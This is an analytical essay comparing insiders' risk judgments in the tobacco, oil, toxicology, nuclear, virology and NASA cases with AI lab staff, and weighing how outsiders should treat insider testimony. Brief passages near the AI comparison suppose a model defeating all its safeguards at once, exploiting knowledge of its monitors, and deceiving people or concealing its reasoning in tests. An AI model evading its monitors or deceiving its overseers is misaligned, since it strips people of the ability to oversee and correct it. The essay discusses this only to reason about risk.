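In 1950 two teams outside the tobacco industry published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, and Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, found that lung cancer patients were much more likely than other patients to have smoked heavily. Tobacco companies employed chemists who followed this research, and lawsuits decades later made their memos public.

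| Year | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviews the studies and concludes that they tend to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer | |
| 1954 | | The companies' "Frank Statement", an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, says there is no proof that smoking causes lung cancer |
| 1958 | Three British industry scientists tour American laboratories and report that all but one of the people they met believe smoking causes lung cancer | |
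| 1962 | Alan Rodgman, another Reynolds chemist, calls the evidence against cigarettes overwhelming | |
| 1963 | Addison Yeaman, the top lawyer at Brown & Williamson, writes that nicotine is addictive | |
| 1994 | | Seven chief executives tell Congress under oath that they believe nicotine is not addictive |

The companies' scientists mostly agreed with outside researchers about cancer, and they didn't need secret results to do so, though Rodgman noted that Reynolds had left much of its own data unpublished because it concerned cancer-causing compounds. The companies were ahead on addiction. The US Surgeon General's 1964 report described smoking as a habit rather than an addiction, and the Surgeon General did not reverse this until 1988. Yeaman had concluded that it was addictive 25 years earlier, after his company's British parent paid for research on nicotine.

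Some of the early denials may have been sincere. In 1954 George Weissman, a vice president of Philip Morris, said his company would stop business the next day if it knew it was harming its customers. A person can say this honestly and still demand more proof than any study could provide. But by 1969 a Brown & Williamson memo described doubt as the company's product, which is hard to interpret as honest uncertainty. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

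The lawyers who searched these archives were looking for the most damaging pages, so the companies may have been less united in private than the memos suggest. A chemist's memo also doesn't show what his chief executive believed. But the people whose job was to study the hazard judged it correctly, so the main failure was that the companies didn't disclose it.

### Exxon's forecasts

Scientists at the oil company Exxon were forecasting global warming by the late 1970s. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers and found 16 temperature projections in 12 of them, dating from 1977 to 2003. Exxon's scientists had made 12 of the projections with models they built or ran, usually with academic co-authors, and had taken the other four from outside research. Supran and colleagues compared each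 projection with the temperatures measured afterwards, up to 2019 or the projection's last year.

Ten of the 16 projections agreed with the record, allowing for uncertainty in both. Two of the other six predicted too much warming and four too little. Some of these misses may have come from wrong guesses about future carbon dioxide emissions, which depend more on economics than on climate. When Supran and colleagues corrected for this, 12 of the 16 agreed.

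They also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100% means a perfect match and 0% means the projection did no better than assuming no change in temperature. The company's own models averaged 72%. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988, which did much to make global warming a public issue, scored between 38% and 66%.

On average, Exxon's scientists predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, the same as academic and government scientists within the margin of error. Being paid by Exxon didn't noticeably lower their forecasts, and they forecast no better than outsiders despite their inside access. This is perhaps unsurprising, since Exxon's modellers worked with university scientists and published some of their results in journals, where anyone could check the physics.

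In public, Exxon's leaders cast doubt on climate science. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough "to make reasonable predictions". In 2005 he said on television that natural variability, such as sunspots, might explain the warming. His successor, Rex Tillerson, was still stressing uncertainty about the main causes in 2013. Yet in 1982 Exxon had circulated a climate projection widely among its managers, in a briefing marked as proprietary. That projection has proved close to what happened, with a skill score of 82%.

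So for the company, this was also a failure of disclosure. Raymond's view is harder to judge, because the documents show what the scientists told management but not what he thought of it. He may have known that his scientists were right, or he may have found reasons to doubt them that he would not have accepted in another field.

Supran and colleagues are not neutral. Two of them have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns urging investors to sell their shares in them, and the Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the research. Some of the internal documents became public because journalists were looking for evidence against Exxon, so complacent forecasts might have been less likely to surface. But the temperature record doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and five of the 12 documents were papers that Exxon's scientists had published themselves.

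### Geologists who doubted the warming

Exxon's climate modellers were a tiny part of the oil industry. Many people who look for oil and minerals seem to have sincerely doubted that humans were warming the planet. In a survey that Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman published in 2009, 3,146 earth scientists answered a question about whether human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. Overall, 82% said yes. The figure was 97% among climatologists who actively published on climate change and 47% among the 103 economic geologists, who study deposits such as oil, gas and metal ores.

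Economic geologists had no reason to lie in a survey about a general scientific question, and many of them openly expressed the views the survey found. In 2007 the American Association of Petroleum Geologists stated that its members were divided on how much human emissions affected temperatures. Scientific bodies in other fields had endorsed the view that human activity was warming the climate years earlier.

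Money is an obvious possible explanation, but the job may also attract or produce doubters in other ways. Geologists learn early that the climate changed drastically many times before humans existed, so a natural explanation comes easily to them. Few of them work on the physics of the atmosphere. Lianne Lefsrud and Renate Meyer studied the views of 1,077 professional engineers and geoscientists in Alberta, the centre of Canada's oil industry, and found that sceptics were more common among older and more senior people and among those in oil and gas. This is consistent with financial bias, but people worried about emissions may also avoid oil companies or leave before becoming senior.

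The oil industry therefore employed a few specialists who were right about the hazard and many other professionals who were wrong. A survey of oil company staff would have reflected the geologists' view more than the modellers', because there were more geologists. A survey of AI lab staff would have a similar problem, because most of them don't study the hazard.

### Toxicologists who work for industry

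In the oil industry's case, the effect of a person's employer is hard to separate from the effect of their field. An affiliation effect is a difference in expert judgment that remains linked to the employer after accounting for training and field. Toxicologists, who study how chemicals harm people, are a good group in which to look for one because they have similar training but work for chemical and drug companies, universities and governments.

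In the first of three similar surveys, 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology answered questions from Neil, Malmfors and Slovic. Those who worked for industry regarded chemicals as less harmful than those in universities and government did, which the researchers called an "affiliation bias". *Intuitive Toxicology* reports these results and is a short version of a 1992 paper that Neil published as Nancy Kraus. Slovic and Malmfors repeated the survey with 150 toxicologists in Canada and 312 in Britain. The table gives the share who agreed with two statements that recur in the surveys. One is that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. The other is that if a study shows that a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure that it causes cancer in humans.

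| Country | Statement | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | A positive cancer test in animals applies to humans | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| Canada | Animal reactions predict human ones | 68.2% | 71.7% | 68.4% |
| Canada | A positive cancer test in animals applies to humans | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
| Britain | Animal reactions predict human ones | 51.7% | 36.9% | 50.0% |
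| Britain | A positive cancer test in animals applies to humans | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |

The gap between industry and university toxicologists over positive cancer tests was 27 points in the US, 16 in Canada and 10 in Britain. The Canadian and British gaps are each about one and a half standard errors, so neither would be convincing alone. Combined, they are about two standard errors, and all three gaps are in the same direction. The gap between toxicologists and the public was larger. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues report in *Intuitive Toxicology II* that 82% of the Canadian public thought a positive animal test applied to humans, compared with 51% of the toxicologists.

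In Canada, industry toxicologists trusted animal tests about as much as everyone else did, but their agreement fell by 26 points when the statement specified a test that showed cancer, compared with 13 points for university toxicologists. In Britain, agreement fell by 22 points among industry toxicologists and rose by two among those in universities. We would expect this pattern from motivated reasoning, because companies want tests to clear the chemicals they sell.

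But there is an innocent explanation. Suppose that 10% of chemicals cause cancer in humans, and that a test detects 90% of those but also wrongly flags 40% of the harmless ones. A chemical that passes is then 98% likely to be harmless, but one that fails is only 20% likely to cause cancer. Someone who knew this could trust the test when it cleared a chemical and doubt it when it flagged one. Most British toxicologists (86%) agreed that tests at very high doses overestimate the risk to people. Industry toxicologists do more routine testing than academics, so they may have seen more false alarms.

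Selection probably accounts for some of the gap. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) describes a British survey in which women rated 27 of 29 hazards as riskier than men did, and were more likely to think that a positive animal test applied to humans. Women made up 38% of the university respondents and 23% of those in industry. If women were 20 points more likely to agree that such a test applied to humans, their smaller share in industry would produce three points of the ten-point gap. Differences in experience could account for more, but Slovic and colleagues concluded that there were too many of these differences to say what caused the effect.

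People in industry trusted the evidence less when the news was bad, but even that doesn't help separate selection from influence. A student who already thinks people worry too much about chemicals may be more willing to work for a chemical company, and she would have discounted the positive test before she was hired.

The surveys also don't show who was right. Every known human carcinogen adequately tested in animals has caused cancer in at least one species, which supports taking positive animal tests seriously. But this doesn't show how many animal carcinogens are harmless to people at ordinary doses, which is what the toxicologists disagreed about.

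### Nuclear waste

*Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers on nuclear waste and other environmental risks. Life scientists saw more danger than physicists, chemists and engineers, so part of any difference between employers could reflect whom they hire. But independently of field, scientists in universities and in state and local government saw greater risks than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or in private research laboratories.

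Profit alone can't explain this pattern, because federal scientists sided with the consultants, while state and local government scientists sided with university scientists. The federal government makes nuclear weapons and is responsible for the waste, whereas states and towns have to live with the sites. Scientists' views therefore seem to follow their employer's position in the dispute, even when the employer isn't a business. This could be due to loyalty, familiarity with how the waste is handled, or selection, since someone who thinks the federal nuclear programme is reckless is unlikely to apply for a job in it.

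The difference by employer was statistically significant at the 5% level, but in a sample this large even a small difference would be. An earlier report, *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes* (Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, 1991), covers what appears to be the same sample, 1,011 members of a scientific society in Colorado and New Mexico. They rated each stage of handling nuclear waste from 1 (extreme risk) to 5 (no risk), and their ratings of nuclear energy production had a standard deviation of about 0.9. With that spread, a gap of 0.11 points between two equal halves of the sample would be significant. Differences between the scientists and other groups were much larger. The average rating for permanent storage was 3.16 among the scientists, 2.87 among members of business associations, 2.26 among the general public and 2.02 among members of the Sierra Club, an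 environmental organisation.

Events have partly supported both the scientists and the public. The scientists considered permanent storage the least risky stage. In February 2014, a drum of waste from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory burst in the permanent repository in New Mexico because someone had packed it with the wrong absorbent material. The accident closed the repository for almost three years, which no one would have expected from the scientists' ranking. But it exposed about 20 workers to very small doses of radiation and killed nobody, which is much closer to the scientists' view of the danger than to the public's.

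Scientists disagree about how dangerous small doses of radiation are. Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006), in *From Experts’ Beliefs to Safety Standards*, describe three views. Some scientists think there is a threshold below which radiation does no harm, and others think small doses are disproportionately harmful. The conventional model lies between them and assumes that cancer risk is proportional to the dose, however small. Many supporters of nuclear programmes say this model exaggerates the danger, while critics say it understates it. In 2005 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that the evidence for the conventional model, which supports neither side, had become stronger.

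Barke and colleagues surveyed scientists at federal nuclear laboratories and members of a network run by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has often criticised nuclear programmes. Members of both groups chose to join, so the outsiders were at least as self-selected as the insiders. Rothman and Lichter (1987) argued in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy* that some influential people's fear of new technology was partly a substitute for wider objections to American society. If so, bias among the critics explains part of the gap between them and nuclear insiders.

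The public also had reason for its distrust, which came partly from the government's mishandling of waste from weapons plants, according to Slovic, Flynn and Layman's *Perceived risk, trust, and the politics of nuclear waste* (1991). People who live near a nuclear plant tend to be less worried, at least in ordinary times. Speakers quoted in the National Academies' *Understanding the Societal Challenges Facing Nuclear Power* (2022) suggested that familiarity with the plant and having its staff as neighbours reduce concern. The industry seems to influence even people it doesn't employ, though worried people may have moved away, and the neighbours benefit from the plant's jobs and taxes.

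### The chance of a laboratory pandemic

The dispute over experiments that make viruses spread more easily involves a risk closer to sudden global catastrophe than any of the hazards discussed so far. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, announced that his team had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. The team wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature, to help prevent a pandemic, but an accident could have started one.

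In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby, who did not do such experiments, estimated the risk of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory did this work:

1. They took the chance that someone in the laboratory became infected from the record of high-security American laboratories. Four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years gave 0.2% a year.
2. They took the chance that one infection would lead to widespread transmission from models of how flu spreads. It came to between 5% and 60%.
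3. Multiplying the two gives a risk of about 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year.

They thought such a pandemic could kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. At a 0.1% risk, that is an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory does the work.

Fouchier replied that an accident leading to onward transmission from his laboratory would happen less than once in 33 billion years, a rate at least 3 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure.

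The two sides disagreed about both inputs, the accident rate and the chance that the virus would spread. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that Fouchier's laboratory would have about as many accidents as other secure laboratories. Fouchier thought those laboratories' records were irrelevant to his, which was purpose-built and had sealed cabinets, protective suits and highly trained staff. Lipsitch and Inglesby also assumed that the altered virus might spread among people as flu normally does. Fouchier pointed out that his staff were vaccinated, that infected workers would be quarantined and given antiviral drugs, and that nobody knew whether a virus adapted to ferrets would spread well among humans.

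Fouchier knew his laboratory far better than his critics did, and each of his corrections was reasonable. But an estimate as low as his can be right only if several safeguards fail independently of one another. Suppose four safeguards each fail once in 100 uses. If the failures are independent, all four fail together once in 100 million uses. If a single mistake also defeats all four once in 10,000 uses, the total risk is about one in 10,000 per use, and improving any one safeguard barely changes it.

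In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention revealed that one of its laboratories had accidentally contaminated a sample of mild bird flu with H5N1 and sent it to another laboratory. Vaccines and quarantine offer less protection if nobody knows a dangerous virus is present. Someone who works with good equipment every day sees the safeguards succeed, and may find it hard to imagine a failure unrelated to the equipment.

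No pandemic is known to have come from these experiments, but that is weak evidence about who was right. If ten laboratories did this work for ten years, each with a 0.1% risk of causing a pandemic per year, the chance of no pandemic would be about 90%, compared with almost exactly 100% if Fouchier was right. Other research may have caused a pandemic in 1977, when a flu strain almost identical to strains from the 1950s spread around the world. Many scientists suspect that it escaped from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

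### Managers and engineers at NASA

In virology the two sides worked at different institutions, but a disagreement almost as extreme can exist within one organisation. The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, asked people at NASA how likely a Shuttle flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle and its crew. Their answers ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and managers gave the lowest.

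Feynman pointed out that at a risk of 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA eventually lost two Shuttles in 135 missions, a rate of about 1 in 68, which was close to the engineers' estimate and more than a thousand times the managers' estimate.

The 24 successful missions before *Challenger* may have reassured the managers more than they should have. The chance of 24 successes in a row is 79% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, and almost 100% if it is 1 in 100,000, as the managers did. The clean record therefore favoured the managers' figure by a factor of less than 1.3, which is very weak evidence. A loss within the first 25 flights had a probability of 22% on the engineers' figure and 0.025% on the managers', so it favoured the engineers' figure by a factor of almost 900.

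Feynman wasn't sure whether the managers believed their estimate. He wrote that they exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability "for whatever purpose, be it for internal or external consumption". NASA depended on Congress for money, and a spacecraft that would probably kill a crew within a few years would have been hard to fund. But the managers also put a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe, on *Challenger*, which suggests they thought it was safe. Either way, someone who wanted to know the risk in 1985 would have learned more from NASA's engineers than from its official figure.

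### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

The Shuttle is the most useful precedent for disagreements inside AI labs, where some employees think their executives are out of touch with the safety risks. If labs are like NASA, the people who test the models will estimate those risks better than the executives do. However, NASA's engineers knew the failure rates of real rockets, and nobody at a lab has comparable data on superintelligent AI.

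The labs' arguments for safety also resemble Fouchier's. A lab may rely on training a model to behave well, monitoring what it does and limiting what it can reach. The risk would be very low if these safeguards failed independently, but a model trying to defeat one might well try to defeat them all. Unlike a flu virus, which can't plan around a laboratory's quarantine policy, a capable AI model may have exact information about how its monitors work. In this respect, the safeguards are more likely to fail together with AI than with flu.

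Outsiders could now check whether lab staff judge evidence as industry toxicologists did. Staff would be doing so if they trusted a safety test when it cleared a model but called the same test unrealistic when it found that the model deceives people. They may also be right, since some safety tests produce false alarms. Researchers could describe a test to staff, ask how reliable it is, and then tell them a randomly chosen result.

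The comparison with tobacco and oil fails at its most important point, because AI companies warn about extinction in public. Tobacco executives denied a danger that their scientists accepted, while the heads of several labs have described a danger that some of their own staff laugh at. The labs' warnings are also about what future AI could do, so they don't harm the reputation of this year's model much, whereas Reynolds's unpublished data concerned the cigarettes it was selling. An outsider checking for a repeat of tobacco would therefore do better to look at specific results about models that customers already use.

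AI could kill the people who build it, whereas tobacco companies sold a product that slowly killed other people. This should make lab staff more careful than tobacco executives, but it is uncertain how much more. A laboratory worker would probably be the first to catch an escaped virus, yet Fouchier's group went ahead with its experiments. Astronauts volunteered to fly on the Shuttle, although NASA's managers did not fly on it.

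These industries are also a biased sample. People remember tobacco and *Challenger* because insiders or their employers were disastrously wrong in public. They are less likely to remember the many cases in which the public feared something that insiders correctly thought was safe. In the toxicology surveys, for example, many members of the public treated even tiny doses of a carcinogen as almost certain to cause harm, and industry toxicologists were right to disagree. An estimate of how often insiders underrate danger would therefore be too high if it were based only on famous scandals.

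Nobody can yet check insiders' estimates of AI risk the way Supran and colleagues checked Exxon's forecasts, because the catastrophe hasn't happened. If it does happen, there may be nobody left to make the comparison. If it never happens, people who said 1% and people who said 20% could both claim to have been right, although the outcome would count somewhat more against the 20% estimate. Survival so far is weak evidence of low risk, for the same reason that 24 safe Shuttle flights were.

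Scientists could judge Exxon's models before the warming came because the physics was well understood and academic models gave similar answers. There is no settled science of how superintelligent AI would behave, so there is no accepted model to compare with an insider's estimate. Slovic argues in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that experts' worldviews and values affect their judgment of risk, particularly when they are working at the limits of their expertise. If so, estimates of the risk of extinction from AI should be among the judgments most open to such influence, whoever employs the person making them. Evidence that lab staff give lower estimates than professors would therefore not show which group was closer to the truth, just as the toxicology surveys did not.

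## How much weight outsiders should give to insiders' judgments

An outsider who hears a lab researcher put the risk of extinction at 10% can't wait to see whether the estimate was right, and she can't fully check the reasoning behind it. The philosopher John Hardwig concluded that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Alvin Goldman was more hopeful in *Experts* (2001). He compared the layperson to a juror, who didn't see the crime but can find out whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight.

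### Defer, discount or weigh

An outsider could defer to insiders because they know the systems. Hardly anyone recommends this without reservation. AI Impacts comes closest when it suggests that people who develop AI for a living probably have some advantages in judging its risks. An outsider who deferred completely would raise their estimate of the risk from 5% to 10% on hearing an insider say 10%. That is correct only if the insider is unbiased and knows everything the outsider knows and more. The outsider would also have to choose which insider to believe. AI Impacts quotes Sam Altman's description of the bad case, from January 2023, as "lights out for all of us". Two months later Yann LeCun said the alignment problem had been "ridiculously overblown".

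Insiders' risk estimates can be informative even if they are biased, as long as outsiders know the size and direction of the bias. If equity halved lab staff's estimates, an outsider who heard 10% from them should think of 20%, and ignoring them would mean ignoring a warning. LeCun more or less dismisses Dario Amodei's warnings, attributing them to delusion or self-interest. Marcus objects that decisions about what to release rest with chief executives who have "enormous financial conflicts of interest". But nobody has measured the bias, and pay and colleagues can push estimates up as well as down, so outsiders don't know how to correct for it.

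The third option is to treat what insiders say as testimony, and ask how likely they would be to say it if the danger were real and how likely if it weren't. In Goldman's example, someone resting in a parked car with her eyes closed hears a man describe the passing traffic, and has some reason to believe him. Then she opens her eyes and sees that he is wearing a blindfold. His descriptions are now worthless as evidence, because he would have said the same things whatever was on the road.

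### What one statement is worth

The weight of an insider's statement is a ratio:

$$\text{testimony ratio}=\frac{P(\text{she says it}\mid \text{AI is heading for catastrophe})}{P(\text{she says it}\mid \text{it isn't})}$$

By Bayes' rule, an outsider multiplies her odds of catastrophe by the ratio of how likely the insider's statement is in a world heading for catastrophe to how likely it is in a world that isn't. An initial estimate of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. If an engineer is twice as likely to warn of danger in a world heading for catastrophe, a warning raises the odds to 2 to 19, or about 9.5%. A reassuring statement that is half as likely in that world would lower the estimate from 5% to about 2.6%. A statement the engineer is equally likely to make in either world should not change the estimate.

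An engineer can't see the future, so her statements can reflect the danger only through the evidence she has. Take the earlier example of a test for whether a model conceals its reasoning, which has a 60% chance of a bad result if AI is heading for catastrophe and a 20% chance if it isn't. An outsider who could read a bad result would multiply her odds by 3. Suppose that she can't, and only hears whether an engineer who has read it speaks out:

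| Engineer | Speaks out after a bad result | Speaks out after a good result | Ratio if she speaks | Outsider's estimate if she speaks | If she stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50% | 10% | 1.9 | 9.0% | 4.1% |
| Joined because she was worried | 90% | 70% | 1.1 | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| Loses unvested shares by speaking | 20% | 1% | 2.6 | 12.0% | 4.6% |

For the ordinary engineer, the chance of an alarm is 34% if AI is heading for catastrophe (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10%) and 18% if it isn't (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10%). An alarm is therefore about 1.9 times as likely in the first case.

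The engineer who would lose her shares by raising an alarm seldom raises one, but she almost never does so without a reason, which is why a statement against interest counts for more. The worried engineer may be entirely right about AI, but an outsider learns little from her alarm because she would probably have raised it after a good test result too. Her silence is more informative because she usually speaks up. The likelihood ratio for an alarm stays below 3 in every case, because an alarm can't be stronger evidence than the test result behind it.

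Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic two months before his stock began to vest, resembles the third engineer, with two qualifications. First, speaking out brought him an enormous audience, and a reward for speaking lowers the ratio just as a sacrifice raises it. Second, his fear rests mainly on the argument that AI will improve itself, which anyone can read. An outsider who has already taken that argument into account shouldn't count it again just because he repeats it, but should count the fact that three years inside two labs did not reassure him.

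The outsider has to estimate these probabilities herself, so she could choose numbers that suit her. She can guard against this by writing them down before she hears what the insider says. Rough guesses can still be useful. If she thinks the likelihood ratio is between 1.5 and 3, her estimate should rise from 5% to between 7% and 14%. She shouldn't ignore the statement, but she also shouldn't panic, since it would take a ratio of 19 to bring her to 50%.

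### Why 1,300 signatures are not 1,300 judgments

More than 1,300 lab employees signed the July letter. Even if each signature, taken alone, had a likelihood ratio of 2, an outsider should not multiply her odds of catastrophe by 2 for each signer, because she would end up practically certain of catastrophe.

The mistake is to treat the signers' judgments as independent. Suppose that each of $n$ people estimates something with an error of variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two people's errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of their average is

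$$\frac{1}{n^2}\bigl(n\sigma^2+n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2\bigr)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

The average of independent estimates would have a variance of $\sigma^2$ divided by their number. The group is therefore worth this many independent people:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With 1,300 people and a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives an effective number of 1,300/390.7, or about 3, so the whole list would count for less than four people whose errors had nothing in common. Ten people with the same correlation count as 2.7, and another 1,300 signatures would add almost nothing to the list because the effective number can never exceed $1/\rho$. Even a correlation of 0.01 would reduce the effective number for 1,300 people to 93.

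The formula applies only loosely to the letter, whose signers endorsed a request and did not state probabilities. Nobody has measured the correlation, so 0.3 is only an illustration. The correlation has to be between people's errors, so agreement doesn't count toward it if everyone has correctly seen the same danger. But lab staff share papers, incidents and colleagues, so if one of them has misjudged the danger, many others have probably misjudged it in the same direction.

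Zach Barnett's *Belief Dependence* reaches a similar conclusion without statistics. Barnett argues that if an outsider could have predicted with certainty that two people would agree, their shared opinion should count no more than the opinion of one of them. He imagines a woman who tells the sex of chickens by their head movements, and millions of people who do it by their strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time. When she says that a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker has no reason to side with the millions, because they all use one method and it is no more reliable than hers. Similarly, if 5,000 engineers think that today's safety techniques will work on much stronger models because they all accept the same argument, their number is no reason to prefer their view to that of one professor with a different argument.

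Some philosophers think this goes too far. Barnett discusses Jennifer Lackey's objection that a person who relies on someone else may still add something by checking the answer or the reliability of the source. *When experts disagree* (2006) also rejects the general principle, which it finds in Goldman, that opinions count only if they are independent. Lackey's point matters for the letter because an engineer who reran a worrying test before signing contributed a judgment of her own, while one who signed because her team did contributed very little. The list of names doesn't show which engineers did their own checks.

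Deference also makes outsiders' opinions less independent. If a thousand professors raise their estimates of AI risk because lab staff are worried, a later survey will show that the professors agree with the staff. A reader who treats this agreement as independent confirmation will be counting the staff's opinion twice.

### What insiders are in a position to know

Goldman asks whether a witness had the opportunity to see what he describes, and the answer differs for each part of the AI debate.

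| Question | What insiders can see | Their advantage |
|---|---|---|
| What can today's best models do? | Unreleased models and raw test results | Clear |
| What has gone wrong? | Logs and incident reports | Clear, once somebody has read them |
| How capable will models be in a year? | Training results and plans | Probable, but modest |
| Would an AI far more capable than people stay under control? | No such system exists | Doubtful |
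| How will governments, employers and the public respond? | Little that others can't see | Doubtful |

*Red teaming existential risk from AI* compares a physician with an eight-year-old. The physician can read a brain scan much better, but her opinion about a coming apocalypse may deserve no more weight than the child's. The essay argues that even experts cannot know the answers to questions that reach more than a decade ahead and depend on several assumptions all being true. This goes too far for the question of control, because how a future model behaves will depend partly on how its makers train it, and lab researchers know more about training than children or most professors do. The essay's argument fits the last row of the table much better.

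An outsider can judge an insider's estimate part by part instead of accepting or rejecting it whole. Suppose she puts the chance of extremely capable AI this century at 30%, the chance that such an AI would act against people at 20%, and the chance that nobody would stop it in time at 50%, which makes the overall risk 3%. An insider who says 80%, 30% and 60% gets 14.4%. If she thinks he has an advantage only on the first question, she can take his 80%, keep her own figures for the rest, and get 8%. However, people who own shares in a lab have a financial reason to believe in extremely capable AI.

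Much of the disagreement may concern questions on which insiders have no special knowledge. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters and the public to predict the American economy up to 2050. Experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Assuming rapid progress, the median economist expected annual growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s, while the median AI expert (a category that combined company staff with policy researchers) expected 5.3%. Knowing how to train a model doesn't tell anyone which forecast is right. But forecasts of economic growth don't show what people disagree about when they estimate the risk of extinction.

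### Forecasts checked against outcomes

Nobody has a track record of predicting when AGI will arrive, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, so it is hard to say how well calibrated any expert is on that question. But people have made many shorter-term forecasts about AI, and some of those can now be checked.

Lab leaders have tended to predict too much too soon, at least where they gave a date that has passed. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Elon Musk, who runs the lab xAI, expected AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. No such system appeared by then. In early 2025 Amodei predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, so that prediction remains open until the end of 2027. His warning in September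 that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months will be harder to judge, because he said only that it could happen.

Other experts have erred in the opposite direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament in which 169 people predicted technical progress and threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields, though not necessarily at labs, and others were superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI actually achieved.

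| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, but the experts were closer. They may have been closer because of their expertise, or because specialists expect more of their own technology than generalists do. The climate questions suggest the second explanation. Climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The climate experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and less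 accurate. The same optimism could have made the AI experts' forecasts more accurate because AI progressed faster than either group expected.

Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical individual in either group did no better than two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend, so an outsider using either method could have matched the typical expert. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's, as we would expect when people's errors are partly independent.

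The institute now runs a monthly panel of scientists, economists, industry staff, policy researchers and superforecasters, called LEAP. Its record on recent progress is poor:

- In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A reader replied that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and four earlier models had already solved three between them, so the advance was smaller than it looked.
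- In spring 2026 the median expert predicted the length of software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The answer was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos with 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

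People who worry about AI have predicted its progress better than its effects on the world. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, three-quarters of whom saw more than a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. At the start of 2025 they predicted the best scores on five benchmarks by the end of the year. Their median forecast was almost exactly right on two, fairly close on two others, and 20 points too low on a test of hacking skill. They were less accurate on questions outside the benchmarks. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. So the group did not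 exaggerate how fast AI would improve, but it misjudged how the public would respond.

Expertise in a field doesn't guarantee good predictions about it. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), language technology researchers guessed which of two research ideas had worked better, for 45 pairs of ideas. The majority vote of five specialists was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. With only 45 pairs, the margin of error is about 15 points either way. The specialists also spent just nine minutes on each pair, so a lab researcher who has worked on a project for months may do better.

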